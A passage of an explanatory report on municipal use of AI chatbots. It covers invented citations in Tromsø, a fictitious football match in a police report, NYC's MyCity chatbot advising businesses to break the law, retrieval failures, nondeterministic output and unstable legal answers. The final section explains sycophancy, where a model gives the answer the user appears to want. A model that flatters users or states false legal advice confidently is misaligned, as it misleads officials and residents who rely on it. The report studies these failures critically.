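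Secondhand figures for 2026 models come from the blog Live in the Future, which quotes hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 from the AA-Omniscience benchmark. The benchmark takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These rates are therefore not directly comparable with the much lower ones in the table. GPT-5.5 reportedly answered 57% of the questions correctly, and 86% of the remaining 43% is about 37% of all questions. A city comparing two products by their "hallucination rate" would need to know which of these calculations each vendor had used.

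The risk of invented facts also depends on whether the chatbot has searched the web or answered from its training alone. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, so an official with a factual question should generally turn it on. But the model may still guess when a search finds nothing useful, and an official may trust the answer more because a search took place.

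Whether a paid account helps depends on the kind of error. Paying customers usually get reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps help with counting, but they can't supply a book title that the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and got 1, the correct answer.

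Models have improved since 2024. The *Nature* article reports that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. One way this has happened is that a model such as GPT-5-mini can decline to answer. However, officials who repeatedly find that a chatbot's references are good are less likely to check the next one.

Even a low rate of invented citations adds up over a long document. If each of a report's 20 citations has a 3% chance of being invented, independently of the others, the chance of at least one invention is about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). Getting that below 5% would require a rate of about 1 in 400 for each citation. The 3% is only an illustration, and independence is unrealistic because one person often prompts the same chatbot in the same way for a whole list, so inventions can cluster. That appears to have happened in Tromsø, where most of the list was bad.

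### Tromsø's report on closing schools

The municipality of Tromsø in northern Norway needed to cut several hundred million kroner to avoid becoming the first large Norwegian city under state administration, according to *Skolen min* (2026), the local newspaper iTromsø's account of its own investigation. The council had decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools. In January 2024 the municipality's top managers appointed a project group to propose a new structure for schools and kindergartens.

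PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), which the municipality commissioned, describes a group under strain. Its school adviser, who had worked on the 2021 decision, left in September 2024, and a hired former headteacher took over. Other members were away for long periods during a hiring freeze. The municipality paid for employees to have accounts with public AI services but gave them no training. The group's list of 21 risks, which ranged from local opposition to late forecasts, didn't include AI, although the notes of one meeting reminded members to be careful about how they used it.

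Someone asked in a comment in the working draft whether AI had generated the sources. Members told PwC that they had started checking the literature list but hadn't finished, and that their deadline had moved forward by two days. iTromsø also reported that someone had warned of errors in the sources two months before publication. Senior managers received the documents on Friday, February 14, 2025, and the municipality published them the following Tuesday.

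The proposal would have closed eight schools. The background report, Tromsø kommune's *Kunnskapsgrunnlag* (2025), included a chapter of research on school size and quality. In March, officials defended the plans at public meetings around the municipality, where many parents and employees told reporters that the factual basis was weak.

Teacher educators at the University of Tromsø then looked up the references while preparing a response to the consultation, and couldn't find several of them. iTromsø published the story on March 27. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, journalists could trace only seven of the 18 entries on the list. One of the others was a 2018 book about quality in schools, listed with a publisher and attributed to Thomas Nordahl, who never wrote it. He said he suspected the group had used ChatGPT or something similar without checking the output.

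If each entry had independently had only a 3% chance of being invented, 11 invented entries out of 18 would almost never occur. The way the group used ChatGPT must have mattered much more than any average rate.

The municipal director, Stig Tore Johnsen, said that people had used AI to help write the report. The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal before the council voted on it, so the invented books never supported a binding decision. Digi.no reported in *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* that Kari Henriksen, the director responsible for education, left her post, saying that a leader has to take responsibility for errors in her area. Johnsen left in the autumn, after the newspaper had exposed possibly unlawful contracts worth more than 200 million kroner and after new internal complaints.

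PwC found no grounds for saying that the invented sources had affected the proposal's conclusion, because the council had already settled on fewer and larger schools. This reasoning is convincing for the general direction but less so for the choice of the eight schools, since PwC itself found it unclear what had decided the proposed structure.

The municipality at first refused to release the chat logs, arguing that they weren't documents, but iTromsø discovered that it had sent them to PwC. After months of appeals, the county governor ruled that Norway's freedom of information law covers chat logs, and the municipality handed over several hundred pages. They showed that the project leader had told ChatGPT not to check the text and sources. This may have made little difference, since checking was the group's job anyway. iTromsø also reported from the logs that someone had asked ChatGPT which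 schools could close. The group may have ignored the reply, but nobody at the March meetings could have asked about it because the logs weren't yet public.

iTromsø had used a language model on the same subject that winter. Its staff built a tool that searched thousands of pages of municipal documents and gave a source reference with each answer, so that reporters could check it. They used it to work out the cost per pupil at each school, and the municipality then put the newspaper's figures into its own school report. So a language model helped produce both those figures and the invented books. The reporters' model worked from documents that existed, and they could open the page to see whether an answer was right.

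The newspaper also counted about 100 arithmetic errors in the Tromsø documents and found several pages copied from older research. A chatbot didn't necessarily cause all the problems in the documents.

### Invented studies in Alaska and an invented case in Chicago

In 2024, Alaska's state education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used generative AI to draft a resolution on cellphones in schools, and the draft cited studies that didn't exist. She said she had sent the state board corrected citations before it voted, but the Alaska Beacon found false references in the corrected version too.

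In 2025 outside lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority, the city's public landlord, tried to overturn a jury verdict of about $24 million. Their motion cited an Illinois Supreme Court decision that doesn't exist, and one of the lawyers had used ChatGPT. In court the other side has a strong reason to look up every case, but often no one has the same reason to check a staff memo to a council. In Tromsø, university staff did the checking, though no one had assigned it to them.

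### The football match that never took place

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, England, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on November 6, 2025. West Midlands Police told Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group for large events that the force preferred to keep the visiting fans away. The fullest account of what followed is *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary dated January 14, 2026.

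The police briefed the group orally on October 7 and again on October 16. At the second meeting the group confirmed its advice that Aston Villa should give Maccabi's fans no tickets, and its chair wrote to the club that day. After strong public criticism, the group arranged another meeting for October 24, and the chair asked the police for a written report to serve as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue." In that report, the police cited a match that never took place, against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, as Maccabi's most recent in the United Kingdom.

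Press accounts that say the invented match got the fans banned overstate its role. The group had confirmed its advice eight days before it received the report, and Cooke, who reviewed recordings of both oral briefings, found that the police hadn't introduced the report's new errors in either one. He also wrote that inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation. But he gives no date for the search that produced the match, so it isn't clear whether the commanders had heard of it by then. The false match was mainly a danger to the second review, which was supposed to test the original decision.

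It was also only one of eight inaccuracies Cooke listed in the report, and he doesn't attribute the other seven to AI. The report said that 5,000 officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police told inspectors they had deployed 1,200. It also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. The Dutch police said that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, had shaped the force's assessment.

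A quick check of the club's past fixtures would have shown that the West Ham match never took place. But some of the report's material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing it.

For more than ten weeks, the head of the force, Chief Constable Craig Guildford, also gave either the wrong account of where the sentence had come from or none. He told inspectors that the force hadn't used AI for the report, and he repeated this to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on January 6, 2026. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination" from a Microsoft Copilot search. Guildford then corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee.

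On the day of the inspector's letter, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired two days later. Copilot's error was a small part of the case against his force. Cooke also criticized the force for exaggerating the evidence against the fans, consulting local Jewish residents too late and keeping poor records. He described these views as preliminary and planned to extend the inspection to six other forces.

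## Missing knowledge of local law and local facts

A chatbot can give a real rule that doesn't apply to the city, such as the next town's rule or one that the council repealed last year. Someone who checks only whether the rule exists may miss this error, though the same check would have caught Tromsø's invented books. Kingsland's ordinance, for example, referred to a Heavy Industrial district that exists in DeKalb County, not in Kingsland.

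### Why general legal skill isn't enough

Researchers often test language models on law, but rarely on ordinances. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a widely used set of legal tests, involves a local ordinance. A high LegalBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer a question about one city's fence rules.

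Local codes are public but hard to collect. Private companies host many of them on websites meant for reading in a browser. To gather 9,239 city and county codes, about 7 million pages, Peskoff's team had to cope with 15-second delays and defenses against automated visitors. AI companies seldom disclose their training text, so outsiders can't tell how many of these codes a given chatbot's model was trained on. Even a code that was included may have appeared only once, which makes it hard for a model to get the details right.

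Local codes also resemble each other because cities borrow from their neighbors. If most codes in the training text require garages to be at least 5 feet from the property line and one city's code requires 8, a model asked about that city may well answer 5, which is correct for most of the other cities.

A model can also present a law as current when the city repealed it after the model's training cutoff. A model trained on text from April 2026 could describe Kingsland's data center ordinance accurately but omit its repeal in May.

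Even the right city's current ordinance may not settle the matter. Peskoff and colleagues describe local law as layers of state statutes, county ordinances, city codes and charters, and which layer controls can depend on the subject. For instance, a city's rule on short-term rentals might be clear but void because a state law overrides it.

Some of the law is recorded as map data rather than text. Halifax, in Canada, publishes its zone boundaries this way, as *Housing Potential Common Data Model and City Digital Twin* (2026) describes. A second dataset shows which by-law covers which part of the municipality, and each by-law defines its own zones. In the by-law for Bedford, the "RR" zone requires a lot of at least 5 acres. A text search can find that figure, but it can't show whether a particular house is in the zone.

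Other facts are not in any law. The city's files may show that a previous owner got permission to build closer to the street, and only a survey shows where the property line runs. Even a chatbot that had memorized the whole code would need someone to supply these facts.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

The usual remedy is grounding, which means tying a model's answer to specific, current documents or data that someone can check. New York City promised this when it launched a chatbot for business owners on MyCity, its new website for city services, in the fall of 2023 under Mayor Eric Adams. The city said the chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, would offer "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses.

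*NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*, published by The Markup with The City and Documented on March 29, 2024, describes tests of the city's chatbot. When asked whether landlords had to accept tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, the chatbot said no. New York forbids landlords to discriminate by source of income, with a small exception for some buildings where the owner's family lives. One reporter got the correct answer at some point, but when ten Markup staff members asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer.

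Rosalind Black, a housing director at Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot. It answered that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that the city had no limits on rent. The law forbids locking out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and many apartments in New York are rent-stabilized. The chatbot also answered that restaurants could refuse cash, a practice the city council had outlawed in 2020. That law was about three years old when the chatbot appeared, so the mistake is hard to attribute to the law being new.

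Missing local knowledge doesn't explain all of the errors. The chatbot also suggested that a funeral home could conceal its prices, which a federal agency forbids nationwide. The testers saw only questions and answers, so they couldn't tell whether the right page was missing from the collection, the software failed to find it, or the model didn't use it.

The city's technology office defended the chatbot as a pilot and told Engadget that the site encouraged people to double-check answers against the links provided (*NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). But according to The Markup, the chatbot often gave answers without links.

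By April 2, the city had changed the page to call the chatbot "a beta product" and warn visitors not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that when asked that day whether people could use it for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes. Adams promised to fix the problems and kept it online. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that when the Associated Press tested the chatbot on April 3, it answered, "Yes, you can still serve the cheese to customers if it has rat bites," and wrongly suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

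The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions that the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it added material from 311, the city's information service. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on December 30, 2025, auditors asked the updated chatbot whether a restaurant could put its trash 5 feet from its property line. The chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. In the city's own review, the chatbot did not answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was.

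A refusal does less damage than false legal advice, so this was probably an improvement on 2024. The size of the improvement is unclear because the city and the auditors disagreed about the accuracy rate. The city claimed that over 95% of answers were accurate. The auditors objected that it had divided by the number of recorded questions instead of all questions asked, which would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. As many as about one question in seven may therefore have received no accurate answer.

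The auditors also reported that 71% of users who gave feedback (50 of 70) were dissatisfied, over two months in which the chatbot received more than 2,200 questions. Dissatisfied users may be more likely to give feedback. The city preferred to count complaints as a share of all responses, about 2%, but this treats everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied, and neither percentage measures the accuracy of the answers.

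Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in late January 2026, while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars and conceded that the saving wouldn't close the gap. A member of his transition team had found the chatbot through the newsrooms' reporting, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by February 4. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) described the city's growing use of AI under Mamdani, who personally avoids it.

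### How retrieval works and where it fails

The most common way to ground a chatbot is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Any of the five steps (splitting the documents into passages, searching them, ranking the results, inserting them into the input and generating the answer) can introduce an error.

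Before the first step, somebody has to choose the documents and keep them current. A collection of web pages for businesses may lack a rule that the housing department publishes elsewhere. *A large language model-based chatbot system framework for urban planners* describes a design for a by-law chatbot that combines stored official data with text it fetches from websites as needed. This helps the chatbot keep up with amendments, provided that the city updates its website.

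The program cuts each document into short passages. The standard setup in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) used passages of 500 characters, or about 80 words. A cut can separate a required distance from the heading that names its zoning district, or a rule from the exception two paragraphs later, yet the passage still reads like a complete rule.

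To search, the program compares the question with every passage, either by looking for shared words or by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. People rarely use the law's own words when they ask about it. For example, a resident might ask about a garage when the code regulates "detached accessory structures."

*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) tests how well search programs find relevant law. Its housing test has 6,853 yes-or-no questions, adapted from a database of eviction laws in American states and territories. Even when the search was limited to the right state's statutes, a word-matching program found at least one relevant statute in its first ten results for only 40.8% of the questions, and a program that compares meanings did so for 50.6%. They found every relevant statute for only 18.3% and 24.4% of the questions, respectively.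 A larger search model did better, and having a language model first write out the legal rules that might apply raised the word-matching score by about 10 points. The percentages may differ for a city code, since the test used state statutes, but residents' questions about garages have the same vocabulary problem.

The program ranks the results and keeps only the first few, so near-copies can crowd out the right passage. Reuter and colleagues searched 362 nondisclosure agreements, which tend to be almost identical except for names and dates. More than 95% of the passages their standard program selected came from the wrong agreement. *NitiBench* (2025) reports a similar problem with Thai tax law. The correct answers came from four statutes, but the wrong passages came from 21, partly because different statutes give tax assessors similar powers.

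A city that loads only its own code avoids confusion with its neighbors' codes. But its rules for different residential districts may be just as similar to each other, so the program can still pick a passage about the wrong district.

**Insertion.** The program copies the chosen passages into the model's input. If it drops the title, the district or the date, a repealed rule looks the same as a current one. Reuter and colleagues tested a partial remedy that takes little computing. Before the search, they attached a summary of the whole document, about 150 characters long, to each passage. The program then chose fewer wrong documents in all four collections they tested, though it still made many mistakes with the nondisclosure agreements. For a city code, the obvious label would be the city, the district and the date the rule took effect.

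Even when given the correct passage, a model can misread it or mix it with what it learned in training. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) examined errors that an automatic grader had flagged in answers about Canadian case law. About 60% of the flags were grading mistakes. In 8% of the flags, the model had credited a true statement to the wrong document, and in 4% it had mistaken a document's jurisdiction.

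Lawyers met these problems early. Reuter and colleagues cite a study of retrieval-based legal research tools, by Magesh and co-authors at Stanford, as part of the evidence that such systems still produced considerable hallucinated content, particularly when the search worked badly. The models behind these tools have changed since, so the study is now mainly a reminder that calling a product "grounded" doesn't show how accurate it is.

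### Tests on zoning and building rules

Models have answered narrow questions about zoning codes fairly well. In *The Costs of Housing Regulation*, Gupta, Bartik and Milo had GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answer questions about the codes of 30 municipalities, and compared its answers with those of human analysts in Massachusetts. A typical question was whether a town required or encouraged affordable housing. The model was 96% accurate on yes-or-no questions. Its figures for minimum residential lot size had a correlation above 0.90 with the analysts' figures, but the correlation across the numerical questions was only about 0.7.

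The researchers used retrieval because models were much better at classifying a single sentence than at consistently finding the right one in a long document, as one of them explains in *Measuring Housing Regulations at Scale*, a post on the blog arpitrage. In a chatbot for residents, finding the right sentence could therefore be a bigger weakness than interpreting it.

The study's purpose also makes its errors more tolerable. If one answer in 25 is wrong, a national estimate of how cities restrict housing may barely change. But a resident who gets a wrong answer about their garage bears the full effect of that error.

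*Zoning in American Cities* (2025) used a language model on a larger scale, to measure how closely the zoning codes of 2,723 municipalities resembled form-based codes, which regulate the shape of buildings and streets more than their use. A human evaluator agreed with the model's classification for 17 of 20 codes. Those 20 were the ten most like form-based codes and the ten least like them, so agreement would probably be lower for codes in the middle.

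Answers about fire safety are also hard to score. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) compared models, including two versions of Gemini 3, on Hong Kong's fire code. One automatic measure, which rates how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer, gave consistently high scores and didn't distinguish between the models. That isn't surprising, since an answer with the wrong width for a fire exit can match the correct one in every other word. A vendor's report of high similarity to official text therefore doesn't show that the numbers are right.

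### One garage, four answers

A Minneapolis resident who wants to build a garage would have to find the rules in a 467-page zoning code. Researchers at the Urban Institute used that code to test several language models, according to The Living Library. A web search could also turn up an old edition, since a version of the City of Minneapolis' *Zoning Code* (2023) dated July 1, 2023, is still online.

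This example uses an imaginary city and invented figures. A resident asks a chatbot how far a detached garage must be from the side property line (the minimum setback). The lot is beside a creek in an overlay district, a mapped area where extra rules apply on top of those of the ordinary zone.

| Source of the answer | Setback | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | 5 feet | The figure is common in other cities' codes |
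| The city's 2023 code | 3 feet | The council raised the figure in 2025 |
| The current code, residential zone only | 6 feet | The search missed the creek overlay |
| The current code with the overlay | 10 feet | Correct for this lot |

The chatbot could word all four answers with the same confidence. The second and third could also include a genuine quotation and a working link, so checking that the source exists would not reveal what is wrong with them.

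To check whether the chatbot's answer is right, a clerk starts with the address rather than the answer. The clerk finds the lot on the city's current zoning map, which shows both the residential zone and the creek overlay. The clerk then opens the sections for both in the official code, confirms the date of the latest amendment, and reads which distance applies when the two differ. In this city, the overlay's 10 feet replaces the zone's 6 feet.

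Asking the chatbot whether it is sure wouldn't help in the same way, because the question doesn't give it a map or a newer code. Giving it the address helps only if the software can look that address up on the map. If the resident's fence stands 2 feet from the true property line, a garage measured from the fence may end up in the wrong place even under the right rule, unless someone surveys the lot first.

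The permit office can correct the wrong figure before construction if only the resident received it. But if the office's staff rely on the same chatbot, they may approve the garage at 5 feet and make the mistake part of a binding decision.

### What the documents can't settle

Grounding works best when the answer is in one place in a current document that the user can open, as with an office's hours, a published fee or a minimum lot size. The collection of documents should be small enough for somebody to maintain. Los Angeles went further. Its chief information officer told Offenhartz that the city closely curated the content of its chatbots, which didn't use large language models. Such a system can't handle unexpected questions, but the city has approved the answers it gives.

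However, many local rules don't contain a complete answer. Under one ordinance in the collection of Peskoff and colleagues, any code enforcement officer "may issue notices of violation." Retrieval can establish that the officer has this power, but the officer decides whether to use it against a family whose porch is a foot too wide. Another rule lets builders use an alternative design if they submit "sufficient technical data," and someone with the relevant training has to decide what is sufficient.

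Experts can disagree about what a code requires. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* excluded 32 of 100 items because of large disagreements among its experts. Excluding them made the test fairer, since no answer to those items could be marked simply right or wrong, but it also removed some of the cases in which an official would most want advice. Scores on the remaining items may therefore overstate a model's usefulness in practice.

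A city could try to rewrite its vaguer rules precisely enough for software to apply. The American Planning Association's *Are We Close to Automating Zoning?* calls it debatable whether subjectivity in zoning is "a feature or a bug." Precise rules make decisions easier to predict and leave less room for favoritism, but they fit unusual lots badly.

Suppose the resident with the creekside lot can't build 10 feet from the line without cutting down an old oak, and asks the zoning board for an exception. The law allows one for "unnecessary hardship." A grounded chatbot could give the board the law's exact wording, the staff report and every earlier case that involved a tree. If the board had granted half of those requests, its members would still have to decide whether the oak is worth more than the neighbor's light.

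## Why the same question gets different answers

Two members of that zoning board could ask the same chatbot about the oak in the same words and get opposite recommendations, even if neither recommendation contained an invented fact or a repealed rule. The difference could come from chance, from how busy the provider's servers were, or from something one member had typed a week earlier. If the members word the question differently, each answer can also shift toward what that member seems to want.

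### Sampling and temperature

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens the model can produce. T is the temperature, a number the provider or a developer sets. Lowering T widens the gaps between scores, so the model picks the most likely token more often, while raising T has the opposite effect.

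Suppose the model is completing the permit ordinance that breaks off at "Applicants must file at least", and it gives "30" a score of 2, "14" a score of 1 and "60" a score of 0. Ignore every other token. At a temperature of 1, the chatbot writes 30 about 67% of the time, 14 about 24% and 60 about 9%. At 0.5, the figures are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is 30.

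Some randomness makes a chatbot's prose less repetitive, which is useful for tasks like writing a birthday greeting. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't turn the randomness off.

One randomly chosen token can change the rest of the answer, because the model computes each token from all the text before it. If a chatbot begins its answer with "Yes", the text that follows will usually give reasons for yes. Two officials who ask the same question could therefore get well-argued memos for opposite conclusions because "Yes" and "No" were almost equally likely at the start.

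### Why a temperature of zero isn't enough

Even at a temperature of zero, where the same prompt should always produce the same text, the output often varies because of how computers add numbers.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004, and round it to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, then 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for each token.

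Horace He, an engineer at the AI company Thinking Machines, repeated a large multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. His September 2025 article, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, argues that a common explanation for varying answers, that graphics processors finish simultaneous calculations in an unpredictable order, misses the main cause.

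He traced the problem to the way a server processes several customers' requests together, in a batch, because this is faster. The software splits up its additions differently for small and large batches, so the rounding depends on how many requests arrive at the same moment. The answer doesn't draw on anyone else's text, but the same prompt from an official can go through slightly different arithmetic on a busy Monday morning than at midnight.

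Rounding errors are tiny and usually don't affect the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one ranks first.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

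He then rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten software was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) applies the same diagnosis to SGLang, another program for running models. It reports that two training runs using a repeatable version of the program produced identical curves.

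A city could use software like this if it ran an open model on its own server, but with a commercial chatbot it would depend on the provider to offer it. Even then, the guarantee holds only as long as the hardware and software stay the same, and the system would repeat wrong answers as consistently as right ones.

### The same legal question, twenty times

If a chatbot gives Feynman's birthplace as Queens one time and New York City another, the difference does no harm, because Queens is in New York City. But when it gives different answers to a legal question, the difference can change who wins.

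Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models answer the same legal question consistently, using 500 decisions of the United States federal courts of appeals. They chose only cases in which a judge had dissented, so that both sides had a serious argument. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names, because the models being tested had probably seen the original opinions in training.

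They then asked three models which party should prevail. They gave each model the same wording of each question 20 times, with the temperature at zero and every other available setting chosen to reduce randomness. They called a model unstable on a question if it picked each party at least once in the 20 runs.

| Model | Unstable questions | Runs that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
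| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude was by far the most consistent of the three models, but it matched the court slightly less often than GPT-4o did, which suggests that consistency has little to do with being right. High scores in the last column were unlikely because the judges themselves disagreed, and random guessing would match the court half the time.

The researchers' definition is strict, because one different answer in 20 runs makes a question count as unstable, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions barely met this threshold. It also misses some instability. If a model gives the opposite answer once in 100 runs on average, there is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that it won't do so in 20 runs.

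A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found none of the legal analysis unsound. The answers in each pair gave the arguments different weight. In a case about free speech and commercial activity, the outcome depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models' answers on that point varied between runs. An official who ran the question once would see one competent analysis and no sign that another run could reach the opposite conclusion.

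A city also couldn't use one model to find the questions on which another is unstable. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions. That is about twice the number expected by chance if each model's instability were unrelated to the others', but a small share of the several hundred questions on which at least one model was unstable.

Reasoning models may be more stable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave 50 of the questions to o1, whose temperature OpenAI had fixed at 1, and it was unstable on 14 of them, or 28%. With so few questions, the true figure could be from 16% to 40%. The model was probably more stable than GPT-4o, but the researchers could only guess why.

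The companies have since replaced all four models, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to a chatbot that a city uses in 2026. The cases were also deliberately hard, unlike most permit applications. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a paper on using language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal words, points out that predicting the winner of a whole case requires weighing every issue in it, which is a different task from interpreting one phrase. A model might answer more consistently when asked what counts as a "structure" than when asked who should win a lawsuit. But officials are most likely to ask about borderline applications, where the model may also assign similar probabilities to different answers.

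### Wording, memory and updates

Answers also vary because officials rarely type the same prompt twice, and any change in the input changes the model's probabilities.

The wording of a question can change a chatbot's answer. One planner might ask whether a home bakery is "a commercial use", while another asks whether the same bakery is "a hobby that sometimes earns money". The order of the material can matter too. If a planner pastes in ten letters against the bakery and then ten in favor, the model's summary may be different than if the favorable letters had come first. The planner can check for this by swapping the two groups and running the prompt again.

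Researchers don't always check for such effects. *Prompting from the bench* describes an earlier experiment in which models used past court documents to explain legal terms such as "landscaping". They reportedly did about as well as human experts, but the experiment didn't test whether changing the prompt would change the result. An official who has tried only one wording likewise doesn't know whether another would produce a different answer.

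The input may also contain text that the official has forgotten. It includes earlier messages in the same conversation, and some chatbots, including ChatGPT, can store details about a user and use them in later conversations. An employee who has spent a month asking for help with a downtown development plan might get a more favorable answer about a new downtown hotel than a colleague whose account has no history. Starting a new conversation with memory turned off removes this influence, although the provider's hidden instructions remain.

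The provider may also replace the model. GPT-5 became the default for Kingsland's city manager in August 2025, and he kept using ChatGPT without having to approve the change. Developers who connect to a model through a programming interface can often request a dated version. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did this, specifying for example the GPT-4o of November 20, 2024, but they warned that they couldn't guarantee their results would be reproducible because the companies keep changing their systems out of public view. Someone using the ordinary website may have only a product name to record.

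### Two identical permit applications

Residents expect a city to treat similar cases the same way. If two neighbors with identical lots and plans apply for the same permit, it's hard to justify approving one application and refusing the other. Human officials are inconsistent too, but applicants can at least ask an official what made the difference.

Suppose that a permit office follows a chatbot's recommendation, and that for one kind of borderline application the chatbot recommends approval with probability 0.8 on each run. One of two identical applicants gets the permit and the other doesn't with probability

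2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

or 32% of the time. The office could run each application five times and follow the majority. The chance that at least three of the five runs favor approval is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

and the chance that the two neighbors get different results falls to 2 × 0.942 × 0.058, or about 11%.

The vote of five makes the chatbot's favored answer more frequent, whether or not that answer is right. If the law requires the office to refuse these applications, voting makes its decisions more consistent but raises the share that are unlawful from 80% with a single run to 94%.

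Voting also helps little in the closest cases. If the probability is 0.55 instead of 0.8, the two neighbors get different results 49.5% of the time with single runs and about 48% of the time with votes of five.

The calculation assumes that both neighbors' applications contain identical text, but real applications differ. One neighbor might write "garage" and the other "detached workshop", or one might attach a neat drawing and the other a photo of a rough sketch. Repeatable software wouldn't remove this source of unequal treatment, and neither would voting, since all five runs on an application would use the same wording. An office could reduce it by having applicants fill in a form with fixed fields, so that the model receives little besides the lot's width and the distance to the property line. An ordinary program or a clerk could probably then apply the rule instead.

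Appeals raise a second problem. If the refused neighbor appeals six months later and the appeals board runs the original prompt again, the new answer won't prove whether the first was right, even if the two match. The provider may also have retired the model by then.

The city can keep the prompt, the uploaded files, the answer, the date and whatever it can find out about the model version. This record would at least show what the official read. Bellingham's mayor, who used chatbots without logging in, had no such record. But the applicant needs more than a transcript, because the board has to judge whether the reasons for refusal are sound. If an official writes down the measurements and the rule that the application failed, another person can check the decision without a chatbot.

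### How training on approval teaches agreement

The variation described so far mostly doesn't favor one neighbor over the other. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer the user appears to want, favors the person who is typing.

The same question gets different answers partly because of how developers turn a text generator into a helpful assistant. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second program, a reward model, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method works because raters tend to choose accurate and clear answers. But if they also slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns that too.

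Training can make a slight liking much stronger. Suppose that two answers are equally accurate, and that raters prefer the more agreeable one 60% of the time, so its odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. In one standard version of the method, the difference in reward r between the two answers is the logarithm of these odds, and tuning multiplies the model's original odds by

exp(r/β)

where β controls how strongly the developer holds the model to its original behavior. If the original model wrote both answers equally often and β is 1, the tuned model writes the agreeable one 60% of the time, exactly as often as raters preferred it. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes the agreeable answer 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training pulls in other directions as well. They do show how a model can agree almost always with users when its raters favored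 agreement only a little more than half the time.

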